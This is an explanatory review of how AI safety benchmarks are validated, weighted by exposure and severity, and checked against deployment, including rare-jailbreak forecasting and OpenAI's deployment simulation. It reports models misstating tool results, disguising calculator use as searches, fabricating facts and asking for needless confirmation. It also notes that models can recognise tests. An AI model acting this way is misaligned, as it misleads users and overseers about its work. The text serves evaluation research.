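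BBQ's accuracy figure combines the ambiguous questions with others that contain enough information to answer. In the 2024 data, scores on the answerable questions correlated with capability at 0.77, compared with −0.37 for the ambiguous ones, so the answerable half may explain much of the link between BBQ accuracy and reasoning. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for reporting the answerable half as a safety result. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias figure in recent commercial releases. Readers interested in bias would do better to look at the ambiguous questions separately.

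### Why disagreement doesn't prove that a test is bad

Desai and colleagues state that they do not treat the weak correlations as evidence that the safety tests were badly built, because safety concepts may have several parts that vary separately. They draw a comparison with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up five signs, including pulse and breathing. Doctors check more than one sign because the signs need not rise and fall together.

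One refusal test may contain mostly requests about weapons and another mostly insults, and both may be sound. But a buyer can't assume from the shared label that a good result on one would carry over to the other, and a developer free to choose among such tests can report the one on which its model looks best.

The sample is also limited, with many small and old models and only a few from late 2025 or later, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Desai and colleagues report that the main findings held when they analyzed models from before and after October 2024 separately. They tested only single exchanges and left out tests that need human graders, so their results don't show whether expert ratings of long conversations would agree with them.

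### Inside one refusal score

A single benchmark can also mix several constructs. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues examined whether HarmBench, the set of 400 harmful requests, measures one tendency to refuse. They used published results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five datasets into one score. Four of the five contain harmful requests. Models passed 92 to 94 per cent of the items on three of those, which left few failures to analyse, but averaged 67 per cent on the fourth, HarmBench.

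Stewart and colleagues could use 398 of the HarmBench items. Of these, 199 are direct requests for something harmful, 99 have the request set in a longer passage, and 100 are requests for the model to reproduce copyrighted text.

They first tested how many traits lie behind the scores. If refusal is a single tendency, one number per model and the properties of each item should be enough to predict which items the model passes. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The best single-trait method gave the actual outcome a probability of about 72 per cent, and a method with a separate trait for each of the three kinds of request gave it about 77 per cent. (These are geometric means, calculated from the paper's log-loss figures of 0.322 and 0.258.) The three-trait method did better in all five repetitions. Grouping the items into seven topics, such as cybercrime and harassment,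 was hardly any better than grouping them by kind of request.

The copyright items stood out most. Whether a model reproduces a protected text probably depends mainly on whether it memorised the text in training, and much less on whether it recognises the request as harmful. Suppose model A passes 20 per cent of the copyright items and 90 per cent of the other items, which are requests for things like weapons and cyberattacks, while model B passes 80 per cent of the copyright items and 70 per cent of the others. Both get about 72 per cent overall, although B fails three times as many of the other items.

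When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, separating direct from longer requests still improved the predictions, from about 75 to 76 per cent. This is consistent evidence of a second trait, but the effect is small. Without the copyright items, a single score is probably enough for a rough measure of refusal, but someone who needs to know how a model handles requests buried in long documents should look at those requests separately.

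The second test looked for differences between developers, using what psychologists call differential item functioning. Suppose pupils at two schools have the same overall marks in mathematics, but one school's pupils do better on a particular geometry question. Overall ability can't explain the gap, so the question must depend on something else, perhaps how much geometry each school teaches. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. Among models with similar overall refusal scores, pass rates differed between the two developers on 13 items. When they instead matched models on their scores for the same kind of request, only one item still showed a difference.

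This is consistent with the overall score mixing different abilities, on which the developers have different strengths. But the second match may also hide real differences between developers, because it uses scores calculated from the same items being examined. The groups are small, and models from one developer share training methods, so they are not independent cases. Stewart and colleagues say that the result doesn't rule out real differences.

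Two language models had marked the replies, and Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it full marks. HarmBench's original marking method might produce a different pattern. The audit also covers only one release of one leaderboard, so other refusal tests may be more uniform.

### Weak definitions and missing error bars

Either check is hard to interpret if evaluators don't say what they are measuring or how uncertain a score is. *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 articles about language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. (Rismani and colleagues' review of ethics measures has nearly the same title but is a different paper.) It concludes that weak links between a task and the property it is meant to measure lead to poorly supported claims and misdirected research. According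 to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), only 16 per cent of those 445 articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

Noise makes a test more likely to pass the first check and fail the second. If two tests measure the same trait but chance accounts for half the variation in each one's scores, they will correlate at only about 0.5. Each will also correlate less with capability than it should, so it will look more like a distinct measure of safety. Saturation makes this worse because when models' scores are nearly equal, chance largely decides the ranking. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

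A team can measure a test's noise by running it twice on the same models. If the two rankings correlate at only 0.5, a correlation of 0.4 with another test is close to the highest anyone could expect. If they correlate at 0.95, a correlation of 0.4 means that the two tests measure at least partly different things.

Vague definitions often left Desai and colleagues unable to tell whether two tests disagreed because one was faulty or because their makers meant different things by the same word. No statistical method can settle that if the makers never wrote down what they meant.

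### Harm and capability are separate questions

WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Capability predicts a model's rank on WMDP about as well as it predicts its rank on QuALITY, a reading test, but the correlation with WMDP is negative. A team that excluded every test closely related to capability would have to exclude both.

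That would be a mistake for WMDP. Like the virology exam, it tests knowledge that may help an attacker, so its results should correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues keep WMDP for a different reason. Its safety score gets worse as models become more capable, so a developer can't use it to pass off greater capability as greater safety. This is a good answer to safetywashing, but it doesn't show that the test adds much information for someone who already knows how capable the model is.

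A score is informative about harm if a different result would change a sensible estimate of the harm. It is informative beyond capability if a different result would still change that estimate for someone who already knows the model's capability score. There is a good case that WMDP meets the first condition and a weaker case that it meets the second. The proportion of a model's replies that begin with a vowel is probably unrelated to capability, but it doesn't help anyone estimate harm.

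A test can be useful even if general capability largely predicts its scores. A Spearman correlation only compares how models rank, so it doesn't show whether a model's score is above the level at which a developer has promised to add safeguards. Some models also depart from the trend. If a developer removes virology papers from the training data, the virology score may drop while general capability hardly changes. Only the virology test would show whether the removal had worked.

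A model can also depart from the trend because it refuses to answer. When Desai and colleagues gave WMDP to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 666 of 1,000 questions, and they counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Even if it had the knowledge to answer every question, it could not have scored above about 33 per cent, and random guessing would score about 25 per cent. Someone who took the score as a measure of knowledge might mistake the refusals for a lack of it. An attacker who got round the refusals could still extract whatever knowledge the model has.

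All three statistical studies compare test scores with other test scores. None of them measured harm, so a test could do well in all three kinds of analysis and still have no connection to anything that hurts people. The 2024 study supports claims about which scores a developer could raise just by making a model more capable. The study of 56 benchmarks supports the claim that a label such as "refusal" is a poor guide to how a test will rank models. The HarmBench audit supports the claim that one refusal score can combine different behaviours.

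Ren and colleagues also recommend that researchers spend less effort on problems that bigger models will solve anyway. That is sensible advice for planning several years of work, but it doesn't help much with a release decision, because the users of a pharmacy chatbot get the current model's errors even if a later model won't make them.

A team should write down the correlation it expects between a test's scores and general capability before calculating it. On a virology exam, it should expect more capable models to score higher, and should look closely at any that don't. On a test of whether a model gives way to a user who is plainly wrong, it should expect a much weaker correlation. If a new test of this second kind correlated with capability at 0.8, the most likely explanation would be that its questions are too hard and weaker models fail because they don't know the answers. The team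 could then replace those questions with ones that every model answers correctly without pressure from a user.

The full study of 56 benchmarks took about 1,050 hours on high-end processors, but a smaller check takes much less computing time. Desai and colleagues have published the models' answers and scores, so the maker of a new test can run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings.

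## Turning test scores into estimates of harm in use

A developer can have a test that measures refusal well, separately from general capability, and still not know how many people its model will hurt. A failure rate is only the share of test items that the model fails. Estimating harm also requires exposure, which is how often the risky situation arises in actual use, and severity, which is how bad the harm is when the model fails.

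Suppose a test suite has 100,000 items spread evenly over 100 kinds of request, and a model fails 1.0 per cent of them, with a margin of error below 0.1 percentage points. The model may fail one item in 100 of every kind, or it may fail every question about drug doses, one of the 100 kinds, and nothing else. If the model is then used on a website where half the questions are about drug doses, it will fail one question in 100 in the first case and half of them in the second. Adding more items of the same kinds would make the overall score more precise, but it would not help anyone tell the two cases apart.

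### What 210 benchmarks report

Few benchmark makers supply information on exposure or severity, according to a review of 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues published in January 2026 and later revised. They searched conference papers and preprints for safety terms and the word "benchmark", then coded the results in batches. After 160 benchmarks, new batches showed no new patterns, and they continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to find common habits, but it doesn't give exact percentages for the whole field, and Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative.

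Of the 210 benchmarks, 79 per cent give a proportion of passes and failures as their main or only result. About 68 per cent test single exchanges, and only 36 benchmarks grade failures by severity. A typical score is therefore the share of single exchanges that the model failed, with every failure counted equally. Two thirds of the benchmarks also lack an explicit statement of the risks they are meant to uncover.

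An attack success rate may not show what went wrong. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examines 76 papers on red teaming and finds that 66 report an attack success rate, while 23 do not define harm. Fourteen of them check for stock refusal phrases, so a rambling non-answer can count as a successful attack.

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses magnifies the effect of how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to estimate expected failures under three definitions: harmful replies only, harmful replies plus other non-refusals, and all of these plus gibberish. If the first definition gave a rate of 0.01 per cent and the second 0.1 per cent, the expected failures in ten million queries would be 1,000 under the first and 10,000 under the second.

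### Adding exposure

Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction for exposure:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into a category. They take it from WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark with categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. For GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024, the calculation looks like this:

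| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Unrefused requests per million of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 84.4% | 0.05% | 78 |
| Hate and toxicity | 86.0% | 0.14% | 196 |
| Sexual content | 65.3% | 5.93% | 20,577 |
| Violence and extremism | 68.2% | 0.79% | 2,512 |

The four recomputed rows match the values in the review's appendix for this model, after rounding. GPT-4 Turbo refuses violent and sexual requests about equally often, but it lets through eight times as many sexual ones because users make far more of them.

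Yu and colleagues say that this weighting preserves the ranking of models. That is always true within one category, because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but the ranking can change when several categories are added together. Averaged over these four categories, Claude 3 Opus refuses 85 per cent of requests and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 refuses 83 per cent. After weighting, Claude 3 Opus lets through about 20 in every 1,000 requests of all kinds and Llama 3 about 14, because Llama 3 refuses more of the sexual requests, which are common.

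The formula counts every response short of a clear refusal as harmful. It also assumes that the benchmark's requests, most of them written by a language model, are about as hard to handle as those people send. WildChat's users may also want different things from the users of a homework site or a bank. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias and present the result to show that even rough prevalence figures can change how a score looks. A developer can replace WildChat's figures with better ones from its own usage records.

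### Adding severity

Requests for sexual content are the most frequent here, but they may not cause the most harm. Many may be for adult fiction, which can break a product's rules without hurting anybody. A single reply that helps someone plan a shooting could do more harm than all of them.

Yu and colleagues show how to add severity with an estimate of what copyright failures might cost the owner of a medium-sized chatbot service in a year. They multiply five factors:

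| Factor | Basis | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a year | 1,000 daily users making 10 requests each | 3.65 million |
| Share that use a jailbreak to get protected text | Known jailbreak patterns in WildChat | 1% |
| Share of those on which the model fails | HarmBench result for GPT-4 Turbo | 0.6% |
| Share of failures that lead to a lawsuit | US copyright suits divided by takedown notices | 0.2% |
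| Loss per lawsuit | Past US awards of statutory damages | $31,591 |

The first two factors give 36,500 attempts a year. The model fails on 219 of them, which leads to 0.44 lawsuits and a loss of about $14,000. Yu and colleagues round each factor and report a loss of around $10,000.

Some factors are much weaker than others. The estimate counts all jailbreaks because nobody knows what share are about copyright. This inflates it, though leaving out people who simply ask for a paywalled article has the opposite effect. To estimate the chance of a lawsuit, Yu and colleagues divide 3,944 federal cases in a year by about two million takedown notices. But takedown notices only cover copying that somebody noticed, and the copyright owner may never see a reply in a private chat, so the chance that any one failure leads to a lawsuit is probably much smaller.

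The $31,591 loss per lawsuit is an average on a logarithmic scale, but an expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few huge awards can raise substantially. For two awards of $10,000 and $1 million, the logarithmic average is $100,000 and the ordinary average is $505,000. By the review's figures, most awards fall between $345 and $2.9 million. If awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the ordinary average is about $400,000, and the annual estimate rises from $14,000 to about $180,000.

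The estimate is still useful because it shows a team where better information would help. The HarmBench figure is probably the best measured of the five, so running thousands more HarmBench items would hardly improve the estimate while the loss per lawsuit may be wrong by a factor of 13.

These losses can all be measured in money, but for most harms evaluators have only grades. Grades can still reveal actions that pass-or-fail scoring misses. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the actions of AI agents under attack from L0 to L6. When the testers added a filter on the agent's tools, the attack success rate fell to zero, but in one episode (2 per cent) the agent still reached L4 by using another channel.

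Severity can also depend on who is asking. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates a reply from 1 to 7 on how likely it is to harm a particular user, and on the same scale for how severe that harm would be. Advice to take on a large debt gets the top mark for likelihood if the user has no income. These grades are good for sorting replies, but a team shouldn't multiply them by frequencies until someone has decided how much worse each grade is than the one below it, since a 6 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily twice as bad.

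### Chatbots and teenagers in distress

Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark that includes both exposure and severity. It tests how chatbots reply to American teenagers with mental-health problems, who may state the problem openly, hint at it, present it as role-play or reveal it over several messages. A language model grades each reply on five dimensions, including alliance building (empathy and understanding), from a scale for judging therapists who treat young people. The grader agreed exactly with an expert on 77 per cent of 30 replies. Most disagreements arose when the expert saw a meaning beyond the literal words, which is worrying because some of the teenagers in the test only hint at their problems.

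One method estimates a chatbot's monthly exposure by multiplying four numbers: the number of young people who use AI for mental-health advice, conversations per person, the platform's reach, and the share of conversations about the problem in question. It then multiplies exposure by severity and by how far the replies fall short to get the "potential-harm burden". The severity weights are 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 for clinical grades of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and were set with help from experts.

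Their results for suicide attempts that led to injury need a check first. The table gives Gemini a reach of 10 per cent, but the survey they cite for reach has a different figure. Faverio and Sidoti (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, report that 59 per cent of American teenagers have used ChatGPT, 23 per cent Gemini and 3 per cent Claude. The table's own interaction counts fit 23 per cent and not 10. They also fit only if the column headed "Monthly Interactions" counts the conversations that got a reply rated below "good", instead of all conversations on the subject. Dividing each count by the below-good rate recovers the totals:

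| Model | Reach | Conversations a month | Rated below "good" | Burden | Burden per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 59% | 370,000 | 12.5% | 15,900 | 43 |
| gemini-3.6-flash | 23% | 144,000 | 9.7% | 7,700 | 53 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 3% | 19,000 | 12.5% | 1,200 | 63 |

The total burden of the GPT model is about 14 times that of the Claude model, mostly because ChatGPT reaches about 20 times as many teenagers. Per conversation, the order of the three models is reversed, and the GPT model has the lowest burden. A public-health agency deciding which company to approach first should use the total, while a school choosing a chatbot should use the burden per conversation. However, the differences per conversation are too small, and the automatic grader too unreliable, to settle the school's choice.

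The totals are rough. The estimate of 5.4 million users comes from a survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, reported in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025). Many of those users are not teenagers in the benchmark's usual sense. The survey also asked about advice when "feeling sad, angry, or nervous", which covers much milder trouble than a suicide attempt.

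The counts also fit an assumption of four conversations a month per user, with 2.9 per cent of them concerning an injury from a suicide attempt. That percentage matches the share of American high-school students who reported such an injury in 2021. The share was 2.3 per cent in 2023, and using that figure would cut every total by a fifth. A yearly rate among students is a poor guide to how often their conversations concern such an injury, because students in crisis may use chatbots far more than others do, or may never mention the attempt.

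Reach is also a weak proxy for use, because someone who tried Claude once counts the same as someone who talks to it every night. Faverio and Sidoti also find that only 64 per cent of teenagers use any chatbot, so ChatGPT's reach of 59 per cent among all teenagers is about 92 per cent among those who use chatbots. The benchmark applies the 59 per cent figure to people who already use AI, which understates ChatGPT's reach among them.

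Several of these errors cancel when one model is compared with another. If the true number of users were half of 5.4 million, every burden would halve but the ratio of 14 would stay the same. An error in the relative use of ChatGPT and Claude would not cancel. Yu and colleagues say their figures help with priorities and comparisons but don't estimate how many people came to harm.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

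All these calculations start from a failure rate, but tests often produce no failures of the worst kinds. As in the crisis test, 1,000 independent trials without a failure rule out only rates above about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A model that fails at a rate p has a (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing every trial, which is still 5 per cent when p is about 0.003.

A failure rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 30,000 failures a day for a product with ten million uses a day. The true number could be as low as zero, because 0.3 per cent is an upper limit, not an estimate. To rule out more than one failure a day with the same confidence, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure. Those trials would also have to resemble real use, or they could miss the conversations in which the product fails.

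Estimates based on only a few failures are also imprecise. *PresenceBench* (2026) found three failures to meet a minimum safety standard in 90 replies from Claude, a rate of 3.3 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.69 to 9.43 per cent, so the upper bound is almost 14 times the lower. In the same study, one way of instructing the models produced six failures in 72 replies and the ordinary way produced one. Chance could explain this sixfold difference, and the paper treats it only as a hypothesis for further work.

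The number of trials a team needs depends on how harmful a mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator needs at least 915 clean trials if an unsafe model fails once in 100 uses, 9,204 if it fails once in 1,000, and 92,097 if it fails once in 10,000. The simple formula above would give roughly half as many, but under both methods a failure that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many trials.

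Running the same prompts again makes a score more precise but may not reveal rare failures. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict from 20 runs of the same prompt 92.5 per cent of the time, and using three runs raised this to 95 per cent. That is a good reason to run each prompt at least three times if the aim is a stable label. But a prompt that produces a harmful reply once in 20 runs still gets the majority label "safe", so a tester who looks only at the label would miss the 5 per cent failure rate.

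Recording each prompt's failure rate instead of a single label avoids this. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* points out that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by a factor of ten in the number of failures they would produce at scale. But repeated sampling can still miss rare failures. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that produces an unsafe reply once in a million attempts. A tester who collects ten replies has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing an unsafe one.

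### Forecasting from near misses

A prompt that a model refuses 999 times in 1,000 and one that it refuses 999,999 times in a million will usually both pass a single run, although the first is far closer to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such differences to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. They call the chance that a query brings out the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

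1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each query in a test set. A tester can run the query many times or, more cheaply, calculate how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful sentence.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
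4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to predict floods bigger than any on record. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the worst query's success probability by the same proportion. Suppose the worst query in 100 succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Another tenfold increase takes it to 2.67, and the next to 1.78. The worst of 100,000 queries should then succeed about 1.7 per cent of the time, far more often than any query in the test.

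Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on Claude models of the time, using requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. But across all the test sizes they tried, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they give a developer false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

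The method also showed that the chance of at least one of many queries getting the harmful sentence could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed. A developer who looked only for a reliably successful jailbreak would miss this risk.

These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to ten million daily uses is a ten-thousandfold increase, and the increase over a year is much larger. The forecasts also assume that queries in use come from the same source as those in the test. Attackers violate this assumption because they reword prompts that fail and share prompts that work. In most of the experiments, the behaviour was one exact sentence or keyword, whose probability is easier to calculate than that of any useful instructions. In a smaller trial that used repeated sampling, forecasts of whether the worst query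 would succeed more than half the time were correct in three quarters of cases.

A newer method estimates how often rare failures occur in fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further for some purpose. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports estimates within a factor of three of the reference rate for 30 of 35 targets. All 35 had at least five failures in the reference runs, so the comparison provides little evidence about failures too rare to count. Some of the failures were narrow coding habits that a program can recognise, but it is much harder to recognise automatically whether a reply worsened someone's suicidal crisis.

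### When a ranking is enough

Exposure estimates need an accurate failure rate, but someone choosing between two models for the same job may only need to know which fails less often. Suppose the models fail 2 and 4 per cent of the time on a test, but 6 and 12 per cent of the time in use. Someone who chose the first model still chose correctly, but any estimate of the number of failures based on the test was too low by a factor of three.

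On the fresh ImageNet test, scores fell but the order of the models held. Stanford AIMS Lab cautions that this shows only that rankings can survive a new test. The order may change if one developer has trained its models on material close to the test and another hasn't. Saturation and reward hacking can also change it. In the example above, the first developer may have trained its model against the jailbreaks in the test. If real attackers used other ones, that model might fail 6 per cent of the time and the second developer's 5 per cent, and the buyer would have picked the worse model.

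A misleading score harms different people depending on how it is used. Stanford AIMS Lab cites Michael Scriven's 1967 distinction between formative evaluation, which helps people improve something during development, and summative evaluation, which judges whether it is good enough. A developer misled by a formative score wastes some training, but a wrong summative judgement can expose people who had no say in the test to an unsafe product. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a small pilot before committing, but a regulator often can't, so it relies more on an accurate failure rate.

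### Rare catastrophes

A team that focuses on how often harms occur may give less attention to rare disasters. Suppose one request in ten billion comes from someone able and willing to carry out a chemical attack, and the model helps half the time. That rate would be tiny compared with the 20,577 sexual requests per million that GPT-4 Turbo lets through, so a team that divided its safety budget by frequency would spend almost nothing on chemical weapons.

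The natural answer is that the team should multiply by severity too. In this example, the sexual replies are about 400 million times as common as the replies that help the attacker. If each sexual reply annoys somebody for a minute, 400 million of them add up to about 760 years of annoyance. An attack that killed 20 people with 40 years still to live would take away 800 years of life. If the attack would not have happened without the help, the single reply that gave it would outweigh the 400 million sexual replies.

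This is a good reason not to weight by prevalence alone, but it depends on two numbers that nobody knows well. A million logged conversations can't show how often a one-in-ten-billion request occurs, and estimates of the damage may differ by a factor of thousands. Adding such a guess to a well-measured total makes the total as uncertain as the guess. Past frequency is also a poor guide to future frequency, because an attacker who finds a method that works will use it again.

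It seems better to keep catastrophic harms out of the total, so that a drop in rude replies can't offset a weaker safeguard against nerve gas. A team can use exposure and severity to set priorities among common harms, and give each catastrophic harm its own entry with its own threshold for action. The entry for a chemical attack would contain an upper limit on the failure rate, what is known about the model's capability, and the evidence that safeguards work.

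Yu and colleagues cite Roel Dobbe's argument that this kind of risk calculation may suit AI poorly, because failures come from interactions between people, organisations and machines rather than from parts that break at random. A carefully calibrated frequency could then give false assurance. They reply that engineers in nuclear power and aviation face the same difficulty, and use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the main sources of risk, then add safety margins for what the model leaves out.

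That is a fair defence of using the numbers to set priorities, but a weaker one of releasing a model because the product of several guesses falls just below a limit. If the copyright estimate can move from $14,000 to $180,000 with a different kind of average, a company with a limit of $20,000 should not rely much on the first figure.

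## Checking test results against what happens in deployment

If a test's score implies something about use, evaluators can check it by writing down a forecast before release, counting the failures afterwards and comparing the two. A company that estimated its copyright losses before releasing a chatbot can check that estimate the same way a year later. A test that yields accurate forecasts is relevant to use, whatever its label and however it correlates with other tests. Psychologists call this property predictive validity. A university, for example, checks the predictive validity of its entrance exam by comparing applicants' marks with the degrees they later earn.

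Few safety tests produce a forecast that anyone could check. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why test results may be a poor guide to how models behave in deployment: tests cover too few situations, their prompts are unlike ordinary ones, and models can often recognise them as tests. OpenAI, where the researchers work, developed a method meant to avoid all three problems.

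### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Have a language model with fixed instructions count each known kind of misbehaviour. Its share of the replies is the forecast for the new model.
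5. After release, count again in the new model's real conversations and compare.

Suppose a user has spent six messages planning a holiday with GPT-5.2 and then asks for the total cost of the hotels. The simulation keeps the whole conversation up to that question and replaces GPT-5.2's answer with one from GPT-5.4. Evaluators don't have to guess beforehand that a question about hotel costs might expose a fault.

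Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details and included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business customers, API users, OpenAI staff, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 cover disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others cover kinds of dishonesty, such as claiming that unfinished work is done.

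The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence because the researchers made them before seeing the outcomes, whereas the forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation, registered a revised set on 20 April, and first looked at the outcomes the next day.

### Forecasting which way a rate will move

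Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of hard prompts that OpenAI uses in its published safety reports and launch decisions. These are real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The hard prompts cover nine of the content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92 per cent), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54 per cent).

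Results on the hard prompts can move in the opposite direction from results in deployment, as they did for help with violent wrongdoing. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on the hard prompts rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent, but the rate in deployment fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. Prompts that an old model failed on are a small and unusual sample of what people ask, so a new model can do worse on them and better on everything else.

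The gap between 92 and 54 per cent overstates the simulation's advantage, though. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts, so the prompts gave no prediction and the researchers counted this as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining comparisons and the hard prompts in seven. In the 14 comparisons where the real rate changed by less than 1.5, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine.

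### Forecasting the rate itself

OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7. Forecast and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are many times more common than others, so even a forecaster who simply assumed these differences would persist would probably get a high correlation.

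That simple forecast is the harder rival. Weather forecasters compare their predictions with the assumption that tomorrow will be like today. Similarly, Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that it would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Six of the 20 categories show how varied the results were, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use (the no-change forecast) | Simulated GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
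|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did better than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. The researchers had predicted that it would do better on average, and the test of that prediction gave a p-value of 0.66. If the two methods were equally good, chance would give the simulation a result at least this favourable about two-thirds of the time.

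The average depends on a scoring rule that penalises a forecast more heavily the less likely it made the observed count. This rule gives common misbehaviour much more weight than rare misbehaviour. Extremist content became about five times as common and fabricated facts only a fifth more common, but fabricated facts affected the comparison about 70 times as much. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have scored better than the other method. The category still belongs in the comparison, but a result that depends on one category can't settle which method is better. The rule also ignores severity, so a team that cares most about extremism should look at the row for extremist content separately.

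The simulation did better than the hard prompts on the rates for six of the nine content categories, with a p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues warn against treating this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the calculation after seeing the outcomes. The correction made the hard prompts look better.

Even an accurate no-change forecast has little practical value for a release decision, because it is the same whatever the new model is like and so can never give a developer a reason to delay. The simulation can provide such a reason. It was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

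A developer has to act before knowing which rates will change. In eight categories, the simulated rate for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate then moved in the predicted direction in five of them, and in the opposite direction for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

For harassment, part of the error came from simulated rates that were consistently too low. They were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. A developer can avoid much of this bias by comparing simulated rates with each other, as Williams and colleagues did when they predicted whether rates would rise or fall. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's real rate would wrongly suggest that the new model harasses people much less.

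### Calculator hacking

The GPT-5.4 forecasts were furthest off for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. In the holiday example, it might add up the hotel prices this way and let the user think it had looked them up. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The no-change forecast was closer at 11.0, about a third of the real rate.

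To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own real conversations. Because the users and their questions were the same, any difference between the two sets of replies had to come from the simulated surroundings. These surroundings caused most of the largest errors. If they had been perfectly realistic, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the live product's, and say they have since fixed this. A forecast for a later model could show whether the fix worked.

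Until then, a low rate of misbehaviour in simulation is weak reassurance, especially when the misbehaviour involves tools. Williams and colleagues themselves say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

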